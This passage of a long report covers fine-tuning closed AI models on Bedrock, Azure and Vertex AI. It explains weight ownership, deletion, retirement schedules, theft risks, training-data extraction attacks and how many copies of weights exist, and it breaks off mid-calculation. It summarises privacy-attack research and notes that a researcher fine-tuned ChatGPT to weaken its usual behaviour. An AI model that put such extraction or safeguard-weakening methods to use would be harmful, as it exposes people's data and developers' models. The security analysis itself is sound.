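Google develops both Gemma and Gemini and tunes them on the same platform, so no technical obstacle prevents it from delivering Gemini adapters to customers. It offers no export function because Gemini is a closed model.

AWS makes a similar distinction on SageMaker. In December 2026, AWS's *Model customization on Amazon SageMaker AI* stated that customers who tune open-weight models own the resulting weights. It presented this ownership as protection against dependence on a proprietary model and as useful for renegotiating costs. AWS published the page with drafting notes still in it, so the wording may change.

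Customers can't always download their tuned weights, even when the base model is open. Bedrock lets customers tune some of Meta's Llama models, but its permissions for custom models include no download action. A customer who wants to keep the weights should choose a service that writes them to the customer's own storage.

Amazon added its own open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026 for software engineering and multi-step tasks. Amazon (2026) wrote that customers see open weights as a way to control their AI, whether by running a model on their own hardware or by customising it. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers can download Ergo from Hugging Face, a public library of models.

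Ergo is weaker than the best closed models but stronger than some recent ones. On Amazon's internal software-engineering test, the scores were:

| Model | Weights | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 80.8 |
| Ergo | Open | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 55.3 |

The three platforms are not known to let customers tune either of the two leaders. The OpenAI models they are known to let customers tune are all older than GPT-5.5, so a customer who wants to tune a model for programming may get a better result from Ergo and keep the files as well. The test doesn't show how Ergo would perform as a shopping assistant.

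### The dispute over dependence on one supplier

Developers have the same reason to refuse to export full-size copies as they have to keep their base models' weights secret. A customer with the files could also remove the model's safeguards, and the host could no longer filter the model's answers or suspend it, because those controls work only while the model runs on the host's machines.

The case against exporting adapters is weaker, since an adapter doesn't contain the base model, though it might reveal something about that model. An adapter could in principle move between two clouds that host exactly the same base model without the customer seeing the base weights. None of the three hosts' tuning guides describes such a transfer.

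The main objection for customers is that they depend on one supplier's prices and plans. AWS reserves the right to change the price of provisioned-throughput commitments, or to stop offering them, at any time. Existing commitments keep their price, but the customer cannot cancel them. A host may also retire the base model, and the customer cannot keep the tuned version running elsewhere.

The retailer could try to copy the assistant's behaviour by recording thousands of its answers and training an open-weight model on them. But AWS forbids customers from using its AI services to generate content for the express purpose of training another model, unless the service permits it. The retailer can still tune a different model on its original sample conversations, which are in its own storage.

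How much a customer loses by leaving therefore depends on how deeply it trained the model. The retailer has only a few thousand examples, so it could probably repeat the training elsewhere in hours, but it would then have to test the new assistant. A Nova Forge customer may have trained from an early Nova checkpoint on a mixture of its own data and Amazon's. It could take its own data to another supplier, but not the checkpoint, and probably not Amazon's data.

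Some customers accept this. In a testimonial on AWS's site, Takahiko Inaba of Nomura Research Institute called Nova Forge "a compelling alternative to open-weight models". The institute used it to build a Japanese model for financial services, and valued the managed infrastructure and Amazon's data.

### Thomson Reuters and Reddit

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, built its own model from open weights. Lorica (2026) interviewed Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, and described the project in *What I learned from companies training their own models*. The company had started with commercial models and fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning, which made the models better at the tasks they were trained for but worse at others.

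The company then compared open models on its own tests and chose Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It continued Qwen's pre-training on 200 billion tokens (word-pieces) that included legal, regulatory and news text, then trained the model to use Thomson Reuters' search and research systems. Because Qwen's weights are public, Thomson Reuters can keep the trained model and choose where to run it.

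Computing for the final training run cost less than $450,000, but Hron put the whole two-year effort at about $40 million, including people and infrastructure. The core team had roughly 30 scientists and engineers, and the company could call on more than 3,000 legal and tax experts. Few companies could match this effort just to avoid depending on a cloud host.

Thomson Reuters still uses closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in CoCounsel, its legal assistant. Its own model handles about 5% to 10% of CoCounsel's AI processing, mostly the review of large document collections. Lorica lists control, legal specialisation and cost among the model's advantages, but does not report that the lack of an export function led to the project.

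Reddit used Nova Forge for content moderation, replacing several older models with one without building its own training infrastructure. If Amazon handles Reddit's model as its guides describe, the weights are in Amazon's storage. If Reddit left AWS, it would have to train a replacement.

Even a company that holds its weights may soon replace them. C3 AI, a business-software company, has repeated its training through five generations as stronger open models appeared. Each time, it could reuse its code, documentation and tests. A customer of a closed model can also keep these.

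## Deleting and retiring tuned models

A tuned model can go out of use because someone removes its deployment, deletes the model or destroys the key that encrypts it, or because the host retires the base model. Any of these may stop the retailer's assistant, but they affect the stored weights differently.

| Event | Does the model still answer? | What happens to the stored weights? | Can the customer undo it? |
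|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a deployment | Not through that deployment | They stay | Yes, by deploying the model again |
| Deleting the tuned model | No | The host deletes them, but the deletion guides give no time limit | Only by training again |
| Destroying the key | An existing Azure deployment did, in about 2024 | They may stay, but the stored files are unreadable | Not after the waiting period |
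| Retiring the base model | Not after the final date | Not stated | Only if the host or developer agrees to continued access |

### Removing a deployment

Azure automatically deletes a tuned model's deployment if it is more than 15 days old and nobody has called the model for 15 days in a row. The tuned model stays in free storage, and the customer can deploy it again at any time. Under this rule, a forgotten deployment incurs hourly fees for only about 360 hours after the last call. But a retailer that uses its assistant only before Christmas would have to deploy it again each year.

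Azure's Developer deployments, which are meant for testing, are shorter-lived. When Microsoft introduced them in May 2025, davevoutila wrote that each would be deleted automatically after 24 hours to keep capacity free for other customers. The customer could then redeploy the same model and continue testing.

On Bedrock, customers delete deployments and models separately. AWS's *DeleteCustomModelDeployment* describes a command that stops an on-demand deployment and removes it from the customer's account. According to AWS's *delete_provisioned_model_throughput*, a customer can't delete reserved capacity before the commitment ends.

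That restriction can also delay deletion of the model. AWS's *Delete a custom model* says customers must remove any deployment or reserved capacity before deleting a distilled model, one trained on a stronger model's outputs. If the capacity commitment has four months left, the weights have to stay for four months. AWS states this requirement only for distilled models, but Bedrock may also block deletion of other tuned models in use, since AWS's *delete_custom_model* lists "conflict" among the command's possible errors.

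### Deleting a model and its copies on Bedrock

Suppose the retailer finds a shopper's home address in its training examples after it has tuned the assistant. AWS advises customers in this situation to delete the tuned model, remove the confidential material from the training data and train a new model. Bedrock doesn't keep the training file after the job finishes, so the retailer has to remove the address from the original file in its own bucket.

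The retailer's staff can delete the model in the console, or its software can send a deletion request with the model's name. If the retailer used its own key, Bedrock also retires the primary grant, its long-term permission to use that key for this model. Bedrock could then no longer use that grant to decrypt a file left in a backup. With an AWS-owned key, the retailer has no such safeguard and relies on AWS to remove every file.

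The deletion request names a single model, so copies almost certainly need their own requests. The customer can give each copy its own name, Region and encryption key, according to AWS's *Copy a model to a Region*. If the customer encrypts a copy with their own key, Bedrock creates a primary grant for the copy job too. These details strongly suggest that copies survive when the original is deleted, though AWS doesn't say so outright.

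AWS's *Revoke access to a shared model* lists steps for withdrawing a share but none for deleting the other account's copies. If the retailer's research account trained the assistant and the shop's account copied it to Frankfurt and Dublin, deleting all three models would probably take three requests, one from the research account and two from the shop's.

Bedrock charges for storing tuned models, so a forgotten copy at least appears on someone's bill. Azure's free storage gives no such reminder.

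### Nova files in Amazon's storage

Deleting an imported Nova model from Bedrock may leave its original files in the bucket that Amazon manages for SageMaker. In October 2025, AWS told customers to contact support if they wanted to clear this bucket, and called this optional. AWS repeated the instruction in January 2026 without calling it optional. AWS gave no date in either version for clearing the files itself, so the safest assumption is that they remain until someone asks AWS to remove them.

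By April 2026, AWS had moved its guide to Nova training jobs into a different set of manuals, and it may have replaced the support instruction in the process. But Amazon still controls the storage. As of November 2026, AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker HyperPod* says HyperPod checkpoints are stored in a service-managed bucket and gives no command for deleting them, so support is still the place to start for customers who want the files removed.

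Customers of ordinary SageMaker training jobs who gave AWS their own encryption key can also make these files unreadable by destroying the key. HyperPod customers can't, because SageMaker encrypts their files only with keys it manages. They depend on AWS to delete the weights, even though AWS recommends HyperPod for the largest training projects.

### Deletion on Azure and Vertex AI

In its encryption guide from about 2024, Microsoft says customers can delete their tuned models, deployments and uploaded training files. Deleting only the training file doesn't solve the retailer's problem with the home address, because the tuned model has already learned from that file.

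Azure keeps three checkpoints from each job, and an earlier one might also repeat the address. Neither the encryption guide nor the deployment guide explains whether deleting a tuned model removes its checkpoints, so the retailer should look for them separately. Microsoft also doesn't give a time limit for clearing weights that a Global Standard deployment has temporarily stored in another geography.

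In a 2023 white paper, Google said that Vertex AI customers could delete their adapters at any time. It also promised to delete temporary training checkpoints automatically within 30 days. Google doesn't say in the paper whether deleting a finished adapter removes it from both the training and serving buckets at once, or whether the copy in the training bucket stays until the 30-day clean-up.

The 30-day rule probably doesn't apply to the checkpoints that Google now offers Gemini customers, because each has its own endpoint and customers would object if one disappeared after a month. The white paper is also too old to show how quickly Google erases a deleted Gemini adapter today.

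### Destroying the key

A customer can also destroy the master key and leave the encrypted files, backups included, permanently unreadable. Engineers call this cryptographic erasure.

According to AWS's *Schedule key deletion*, AWS deletes a key only after a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, which the customer chooses. AWS's *schedule_key_deletion* states that the customer can cancel the deletion until the period ends. Once the key is deleted, everything encrypted with it is unrecoverable. The wait protects customers from a serious mistake, because a company that used one key for five assistants would lose all five.

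Bedrock uses AWS-owned keys by default, and customers can't schedule those keys for deletion. A retailer that wants cryptographic erasure must therefore choose its own key when it creates the model. It must also check which key protects each copy, because destroying the research account's key would leave the shop's copy readable if the shop's account had encrypted it with an AWS-owned key.

If the retailer made the secret part of an AWS key itself and imported it, deleting only that part is reversible because, as AWS explains, the customer can import it again. Permanent erasure requires deleting the whole key. With a multi-Region key, which has matching versions in several Regions, deleting one replica isn't enough because another version can still decrypt the data.

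Azure also delays the destruction of keys. Microsoft's older guide requires customers to turn on Soft Delete, which keeps a deleted key recoverable for a period, and Do Not Purge, which prevents anyone from destroying the key before that period ends. The guide doesn't specify the length of the period.

On Azure, the retailer should remove the deployment first, because an existing deployment can keep serving requests after the customer deletes the key. The retailer should also avoid switching the resource back to Microsoft's keys before deleting its own. Microsoft's keys would then protect the data, and destroying the retailer's key would no longer make the weights unreadable.

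### What a customer can prove

The retailer may have to show a regulator, or the shopper whose address it used, that the old model no longer exists. But when the retailer's software deletes a model from Bedrock, AWS returns an empty response, with no receipt, list of deleted files or date of final erasure. In its deletion guide, AWS says only that the model "is then deleted", and gives no limit on how long files may remain in storage or backups.

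The retailer can collect some indirect evidence by saving the deletion request and checking that the model has disappeared from the console. If it used its own key, it should also find a record of the grant's retirement in the log of Bedrock's requests to the key service. That record would show that Bedrock had given up its permission to use the key for that model, but not that Amazon had deleted the file.

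Destroying the key gives the retailer stronger evidence of deletion, because it no longer has to know where every encrypted file is. The retailer still has to trust that the host kept no readable weights or unwrapped data keys.

The AWS and Microsoft deletion instructions discussed here do not offer a certificate of erasure. A host's general contract may set time limits for deleted data and backups, and a large customer may be able to negotiate a written confirmation. The retailer should settle these terms before it uploads any personal data.

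### OpenAI's closure of its own fine-tuning service

Customers can also lose a tuned model because the developer stops offering it. OpenAI has let businesses fine-tune its models directly, without going through Azure, but it is closing this service in stages. OpenAI announced the following dates:

| Date | Who can no longer start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model |
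| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers of the self-serve service |

Existing tuned models keep working as long as their base models do. OpenAI says it will disable them when the base model is "deprecated", which is confusing because it also uses that word for models that still work but have a shutdown date. In the same notice, OpenAI says that tuned models follow their base models' shutdown schedule, so the shutdown date is the one that applies.

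Many tuned models had reached that date by December 2026. As of August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed tuned versions of six models for shutdown on 23 October: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, babbage-002 and davinci-002. By November, OpenAI had removed them from its list of upcoming shutdowns, which suggests it kept to the schedule. Babbage-002 and davinci-002 are exceptions to the usual rule, because their base versions were due to shut down on 28 September, 25 days before the tuned versions.

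OpenAI recommended untuned models as replacements. For tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, it suggested GPT-5.4 nano, which it has since scheduled for shutdown on 1 April 2027. A customer who followed that advice in October would have to move again about five months later.

OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, eight days after it stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs from the remaining customers. A customer who tuned GPT-4.1 on 5 January could use the tuned model for nine days. OpenAI gave notice on 14 October, three months ahead, although its policy is to give at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. OpenAI doesn't explain the shorter notice.

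In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer asked whether the money and computing spent on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. The customer can reuse the training examples and tests, but the tuned model will become unavailable through OpenAI's standard service in January.

### Later dates on Azure

Tuned versions of the same OpenAI models last longer on Azure. Microsoft retires them in two phases. After the training retirement date, customers can't train new versions but can still deploy the ones they have. After the deployment retirement date, requests and new deployments return errors. The table compares OpenAI's dates with the ones Microsoft had scheduled as of June 2026.

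| Base model | Tuned versions stop on OpenAI's service | Tuned versions stop on Azure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 23 October 2026 | 14 October 2027 |
| o4-mini | 23 October 2026 | 16 October 2027 |

Customers who already have a tuned GPT-4.1 nano or o4-mini on Azure get almost a year of extra time. A business that tuned one directly with OpenAI can't download the weights and move them to Azure. It would have to train again there, and if Microsoft kept to its schedule, Azure has been closed to new customers of these models since October.

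Microsoft has changed its dates before. In February 2026, davevoutila gave 31 March 2027 as the end date for tuned GPT-4o models, and by May Microsoft had postponed it by six months. Customers can't count on another extension, though, because Microsoft says it grants no individual exceptions and reserves the right to retire a model early if it finds a security or compliance problem.

The schedule also shows that Microsoft keeps a base model's weights in some form after retiring the model. It planned to retire the base versions of these models in October 2026 but to keep tuned versions running until October 2027. Running a tuned version requires the base weights, whether it is stored as an adapter or as a merged copy.

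### Retirement on Bedrock and Vertex AI

When AWS moves a tuned model's base model to Legacy status on Bedrock, the limits that applied to Claude 3 Haiku take effect, and customers can't buy new reserved capacity for the model. AWS also warns that existing customers may lose access to a Legacy model after 15 days without use.

This is harsher than Azure's 15-day rule. A retailer whose Azure deployment is deleted in January can redeploy the model in November if its retirement date hasn't passed. On Bedrock, a retailer that stops using a Legacy model after Christmas might not get it back. AWS includes the warning in its rules for customised models, so customers should assume it applies to both tuned and base models.

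For models launched before 7 September 2026, the Legacy period lasts at least six months, and the developer may raise the price after the first three months. For newer models, AWS gives either six months or 45 days, depending on the model. In 45 days, the retailer would have to choose a new model, tune it again if that is possible, and test the result, so it should check the notice period before tuning.

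AWS doesn't directly say what happens to a tuned model after its base model reaches end of life. Tuned versions of Claude 3 Haiku most likely stopped working when the base model did in September, since an adapter would have had nothing to run on.

Customers who tuned Meta's Llama models on Bedrock face the same problem. AWS moved most of its remaining Llama models to Legacy status on 30 September 2026 and plans to retire them on 30 March 2027. Those customers can download Llama itself elsewhere, but not their tuned versions.

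A tuned Gemini model depends on its base model in the same way, if Google still stores it as an adapter. Google's 2023 white paper doesn't include retirement dates or explain what happens to an adapter when Google retires the base model, so a customer can't use it to work out how long a tuned Gemini 3.5 Flash will last.

### Whether the hosts erase retired weights

OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS explain in their retirement policies when a model will stop answering requests, but none of them promises to erase customers' tuned weights at that point. OpenAI defines "shutdown" as the point when a model stops accepting requests through its standard service. When it wrote in the August notice that it was "removing fine-tuned versions", it most likely meant that customers would lose access to them, not that it would erase the weights, because the phrase appears above a list of shutdown dates.

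Microsoft describes a retired base model as "removed from service" and returns the error "410 Gone" to anyone who calls it. This standard internet code means that something is no longer available at an address, but it doesn't show whether the files behind that address still exist. Microsoft plans to run tuned models for a year after their base versions retire, so the weights can remain after a base model is removed from service.

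AWS comes closest to describing erasure, since it says it removes a model from all its Regions after the end-of-life date. But it also allows continued access by private arrangement, which would require someone to keep the weights. OpenAI similarly offers some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Both offers concern models in general, and neither company says whether it keeps every customer's tuned version in case someone asks for it.

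The companies may well erase retired tuned models after a while, since old files cost money to store and have little use. But a customer that needs the weights gone should delete the model and all its copies before retirement, while the deletion commands still work. It should also destroy its own key if it has one and nothing else depends on it.

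## What a stolen tuned model would give a thief

As long as a host keeps a tuned model's weights, someone could steal them. The stored files are encrypted, so a thief would also need the data key or would have to copy readable weights from a serving machine's memory. The value of a readable copy depends on whether the thief has an adapter alone, an adapter with its base model, or a full-size copy.

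| | Adapter alone | Adapter and base model | Full-size copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the thief run the tuned model? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What capability does the thief gain? | None | The tuned model and the original base model | The tuned model, with most of the base model's abilities |
| What does the customer lose? | Hints about its training data | Exclusive use of its model, and possibly some training data | The same, probably with more training data at risk |
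| What does the developer lose? | Details such as layer sizes | The base model | Nearly everything in the base model |

### An adapter without its base model

In the LoRA formula, the adapter holds only BA, the change from the base matrix W. BA doesn't reveal W, because any W of the right shape is compatible with the same BA. The adapter is also far too small to contain W.

The thief can't run the adapter without the base model, because the adapter only corrects the base model's results. Attaching it to an open model wouldn't help, because the dimensions would probably not match. Even if they did, the adapter would be correcting for weights that the open model doesn't have.

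An adapter reveals some facts about the base model. The shapes of the matrices A and B give the width of each adapted layer and the rank of the adapter. The file normally labels the layers too, so an engineer could count them and perhaps estimate the size of the whole model. Developers of closed models mostly keep these figures secret, but a competitor couldn't build the model from them.

The customer's training data may also leave traces in the tuned model. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters for a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on 18 public datasets from five fields: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. Rane reduced each adapter to 48 statistics, mostly about the size of its changes, and tested whether a simple classifier could identify the field of a dataset left out of the classifier's training. The classifier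 was right 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Rane doesn't treat this result as established, because the more cautious uncertainty range is 19% to 64%.

The classifier was much better at identifying a dataset when it already had one adapter trained on it. It then correctly matched every other adapter trained on that dataset. This still worked when the two training runs used largely different examples from the dataset.

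A thief would find it hard to repeat this with a closed model. The classifier learned from other adapters that were built for the same base model and trained on known data, and customers of closed models can't download such adapters. But Rane's 48 statistics leave out much of the information in an adapter, so a better method might find more.

A stolen adapter can also become more useful later, because the thief can run the retailer's assistant if the base model leaks or its developer releases the weights. Deleting the tuned model from the platform wouldn't remove the thief's copy.

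### An adapter with its base model

A thief who has the weights of both the base model and the adapter can run the assistant on private hardware, where the host can't filter its answers or suspend it. The base model is more valuable, because the thief can also use it without the adapter or tune it for something else. On Bedrock, a customer's reserved machines can read both sets of weights, so an attacker who controlled one of those machines might get both.

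A thief may gain only modest capability from the models that customers can tune today. Someone who only wanted a capable programming model, for instance, could legally download Amazon's open-weight Ergo, which may well do better than the tunable OpenAI models. The theft would still hurt the developer, which would lose control of a product it sells and have its design exposed to competitors.

Having the base model also makes it easier to find out what the customer trained on. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and tries to find out whether it was in the training data. Confirming this can itself be damaging. For instance, if the data came only from patients with one disease, it would reveal that the person in the record has that disease.

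Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on three open models in *LoRA-Leak*. In one test, they trained an adapter for Llama-2 on 8,000 medical exam questions, then tried to tell 512 of those questions from 512 others. Their best attack using the tuned model alone scored 0.689, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparing the tuned model's predictions with the base model's raised the score to 0.775, which means the attack would rank a question from the training set above one from outside it about 78% of the time.

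Other methods use the base and tuned weights together to infer what the training data was like. *WARP* (2026) describes a way to estimate how much of the data covers each subject. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a way to select texts similar to the training data from another collection. Both methods could show a competitor what kind of data to collect, though neither would directly give the thief the retailer's conversations.

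### Training data in a tuned model's answers

A thief can get at the training data more directly by running the model. AWS warns that a tuned model can repeat the data it learned from. Recent experiments show that this risk depends heavily on how often a piece of information appears in the training set.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers among 75,000 ordinary training examples, some once and others up to 50 times. They used this data to train rank-16 LoRA adapters for four open models with about one to two billion weights each. They then gave each tuned model the text that came just before a planted item and checked whether the item appeared in the answer.

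The researchers recovered 16% of the items that appeared five times from LLaMA-3.2-1B, 64% of those that appeared ten times and 95% of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma-2-2B leaked items after fewer appearances, with 47% recovered at five and 88% at ten. Gemma-3-1B leaked almost nothing at ten appearances but 62% at 50. In a separate test on Gemma-2-2B with 50 items, they recovered none that appeared only once.

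For the retailer, this means that a customer who wrote in ten times, with the same email address in every message, is at much greater risk than one who wrote once. Removing repeated personal details before training is a simple way to reduce that risk. The percentages may not carry over to a shopping assistant, because nearly half of the ordinary examples taught the models to pick out personal information, which may have made them more likely to produce it. The researchers also caution that larger and proprietary models may behave differently.

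They found one defence that stopped every attack they tried, differentially private training, which limits the influence of each example and adds random noise. They recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts against models trained this way, but the models were also less accurate. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, LLaMA-3.2-1B's accuracy fell from 79% to 47%, and Gemma-2-2B's from 87% to 74%.

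An earlier study, *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025), was more reassuring about adapters. Wang and Li tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers, generated 1,000 texts from each model and ran them through a plagiarism detector. When each training text appeared 20 times in the training data, the detector found paraphrased training text in more than half of the output from a fully fine-tuned model, but almost none in the output from a LoRA-tuned one.

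The two studies' results probably differ because they model different attackers. Wang and Li generated each text without a prompt, while Noor and colleagues prompted the model with the words that preceded the secret. The placement of the adapters may also matter. Wang and Li adapted only the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other, while Noor and colleagues also adapted the feed-forward layers. Ran and colleagues found that limiting a Llama-2 adapter to the attention layers cut their best attack's score on news articles from 0.765 to 0.601. An adapter seems unlikely to reveal its training data unprompted, but may well complete a record that the attacker already knows in part.

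Anyone who can question the assistant can try to extract personal details from its training data. But a thief can ask millions of questions without paying the host or appearing in its logs, and can see the exact probability the model gives to every possible next word. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, used such probabilities to recover the email addresses, cities and birth dates of named people from fully fine-tuned medical and legal models. The personal details were invented, so no real person was exposed. Knowing even a little about someone, such as their symptoms, substantially improved the results.

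### A full-size copy

Most of the value of a full-size copy comes from the developer's work. Fine-tuning starts from the base weights and usually changes them only slightly. *ZipLLM* (2025) compared the open model Llama-3.1-8B with three fine-tuned versions and found small differences in the weights, clustered around zero.

*TopoTuner* (2026) gives figures for three open models with seven to eight billion weights, after full fine-tuning on school mathematics problems:

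| Model | Weights that changed by more than one millionth |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | 31% |

More than two-thirds of each tuned model was therefore practically identical to the base. The average change across a model was 13% to 26% of a weight's original value, although weights that start near zero inflate that average. A longer training run, such as Nova Forge allows, could move a model further from its base.

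Stealing such a copy is close to stealing the base model. The thief gets its language ability, general knowledge and most of its skills without paying for the original training. Fine-tuning may have made the model worse at some unrelated tasks, but the thief can tune it again. A merged copy is even closer to the base model, because every layer the adapter didn't change is identical to the developer's original.

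The developer's own training data is also at risk. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how a researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service to weaken its usual behaviour. The altered model then reproduced pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. The researcher needed only a customer's access, whereas a thief with the full weights could keep training the model with no provider to stop it.

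The theft of a full-size copy harms the customer at least as much as the theft of an adapter together with its base model. If Wang and Li's result holds for larger models, a fully fine-tuned model also repeats more of its training text than a LoRA-tuned one.

### Recovering the base model from several merged copies

A merged copy has the adapter mixed into the base weights. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) showed in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* that someone with several merged copies of the same base can often recover the original weights. Each copy is the same base weights, W, plus a different change, and LoRA forces every change to have a simple, low-rank structure. With enough copies, only one W fits them all, so the method can estimate it very precisely. It needs neither the separate adapters nor any training data.

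The researchers tested the recovery method on three models, including two versions of Mistral-7B. The table shows the typical squared error per weight before recovery, using one of the tuned copies as a guess at the original, and after recovery.

| Model | Merged copies used | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, an image classifier | 5 | 10⁻⁴·⁶ | 10⁻¹⁵·⁹ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator | 5 | 10⁻⁶·⁹ | 10⁻¹⁷·⁸ |
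| Mistral-7B after supervised fine-tuning | 12 | 10⁻⁸·⁷ | 10⁻¹⁶·⁵ |
| Mistral-7B after preference training | 8 | 10⁻⁹·⁹ | 10⁻²²·¹ |

The recovered models behaved almost exactly like the originals. The Stable Diffusion result is the most realistic, because the adapters came from a public marketplace. The researchers made the Mistral copies themselves, using overlapping parts of the same datasets.

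The method works on merged LoRA copies, but the researchers left full fine-tuning as an open and probably harder problem. Higher ranks also make recovery harder. In their image classifier tests, precision fell sharply when the rank rose from 16 to 32. The researchers expected later methods to need fewer copies.

In 2024, they knew of no defence. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed one for models that run on phones and similar devices. The defence removes an important part of the base weights and supplies that part only through protected adapters. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the attack could no longer recover the original weights accurately, even with many adapters. *LoREnc* still treated the 2024 method as the state of the art in weight recovery. The defence is for files already in the user's hands, unlike those of a closed model on a cloud platform.

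Recovering the base model would matter on the three platforms only if the host stores merged copies, which none of them has confirmed, and it would require thefts from several customers who had tuned the same base. An intruder who could reach that many files in one of Amazon's model deployment accounts might find the base model in another bucket and not need the method. The method would be more useful to someone who collected merged copies from separate leaks.

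Horwitz and colleagues worried mainly that an attacker could recover a model as it was before safety training. That danger is smaller here because customers normally start from a finished model, already trained to refuse harmful requests, and recovery would return that same model. Nova Forge is an exception, since its customers can start from earlier checkpoints. Recovery would also expose each customer's adapter, which is what remains after subtracting W from that customer's merged copy.

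### Imitation and stolen access

A competitor can also copy a model's behaviour without access to its files, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies warned that six Chinese AI firms had done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

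Imitating a model from its answers produces a new model with different weights, which may match the original on the questions the imitator asked and do worse elsewhere. Encryption and storage controls don't prevent this, because the platform sends out those answers in normal use. The host has to look for suspicious patterns of use and limit how much one customer can ask. A rival could imitate the retailer's assistant this way by posing as a shopper and recording its replies.

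Criminals also steal access, for example by taking the retailer's API key and selling use of its assistant. They never get the weights, so cancelling the key ends the theft.

### The public record of incidents

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone stealing tuned closed weights from Bedrock, Vertex AI or Azure OpenAI. However, *ModeLeak*, by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 security researchers, showed that such a theft was plausible on Vertex AI. Once a customer deployed a malicious model there, it could copy out the customer's other tuned models and adapters. Unit 42 refers to language-model adapters in general and doesn't single out Gemini's. Google fixed the two flaws involved, according to SC Media's *Google fixes 2 Vertex AI flaws that could lead to privilege escalation*. Unit 42 later found another weakness, in the software that customers use to upload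 their own models to Vertex AI.

The closest known case of theft happened at Fireworks AI, a smaller company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Fireworks discovered an intrusion on 6 October 2026, and on 24 October attackers reached its development machines through another cloud provider. 林 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險*, wrote that the attackers gained access to customers' datasets and incomplete model weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, mentioned datasets and "other AI-related data" but not weights. Neither report establishes whether any of the weights belonged to a closed model. The software company Notion announced that the breaches had affected some of its own customers.

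The lack of reported thefts from the three large platforms is only weak evidence that their customers' weights are safe. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. The customer's key log doesn't record copying from a server's memory. A host that does discover a theft may tell the affected customers privately, and neither the customers nor the thief would have much reason to publicise it.

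Public information can also be late or incomplete. In its first notice, Fireworks said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. The second intrusion followed, and the company updated its notice on 9 November, 16 days after the attackers reached its development machines.

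## How many further copies fine-tuning creates

A thief needs only one poorly protected copy of a model's weights, so the number of copies matters to the developer. Fine-tuning can add thousands of complete copies or almost none, depending on how the host stores the results.

### What counts as a copy

Suppose the retailer's job saves three checkpoints, including the final one, in a single region, and two machines run the finished assistant. The count depends on the form of the weights:

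| Quantity | Stored as an adapter | Stored as a full-size copy |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned models | 1 | 1 |
| Stored adapter sets | 3 | 0 |
| Stored full-size copies | 0 | 3 |
| Further complete copies in memory | 0, if the assistant shares a running base model | 2 |

Each training job that produces new weights adds a tuned model. Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* describes how a customer can start a new job from a tuned model or one of its checkpoints. A retailer that did this every month and deleted nothing would have 12 tuned models after a year.

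Checkpoints count as stored sets because customers can deploy them or train them further. Regional copies count too, since each is a separate file. Microsoft (2025) announced in October that customers could "copy fine-tuned models across Azure regions", which suggests that Azure stores another set in the destination region. Customers could also pause a job and resume it without losing progress, so Azure must keep the unfinished weights somewhere during the pause.

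Backups should also be counted, because a thief who can decrypt a backup gains as much as from stealing the original. But the hosts don't publish how many backups they keep, so the totals below leave them out and the real totals could be higher.

A model trained only on another model's answers is not a copy of that model, since the two need not share any weights. If a customer trains a small Nova model on a larger one's answers, the result counts only as a tuned version of the small model.

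Tuned versions of open-weight models don't count either. According to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, customers can produce complete sets of weights by fully fine-tuning models such as Llama 3.1. But anyone can already download the original models, so these weights don't expose a developer's secret.

### A formula and an invented platform

For a group of tuned models with the same number of checkpoints and regions,

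stored sets = tuned models × checkpoints kept × regional copies

Adapters and full-size copies need separate calculations because a thief gains much more from a full-size copy. Suppose a hypothetical platform has 10,000 tuned models, 5% of them full-size, and keeps three checkpoints of each model in each of two regions.

- Adapters: 9,500 × 3 × 2 = 57,000 sets
- Full-size copies: 500 × 3 × 2 = 3,000 sets

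The total is 60,000 sets whatever the full-size share, but the share decides how many of them contain the developer's model:

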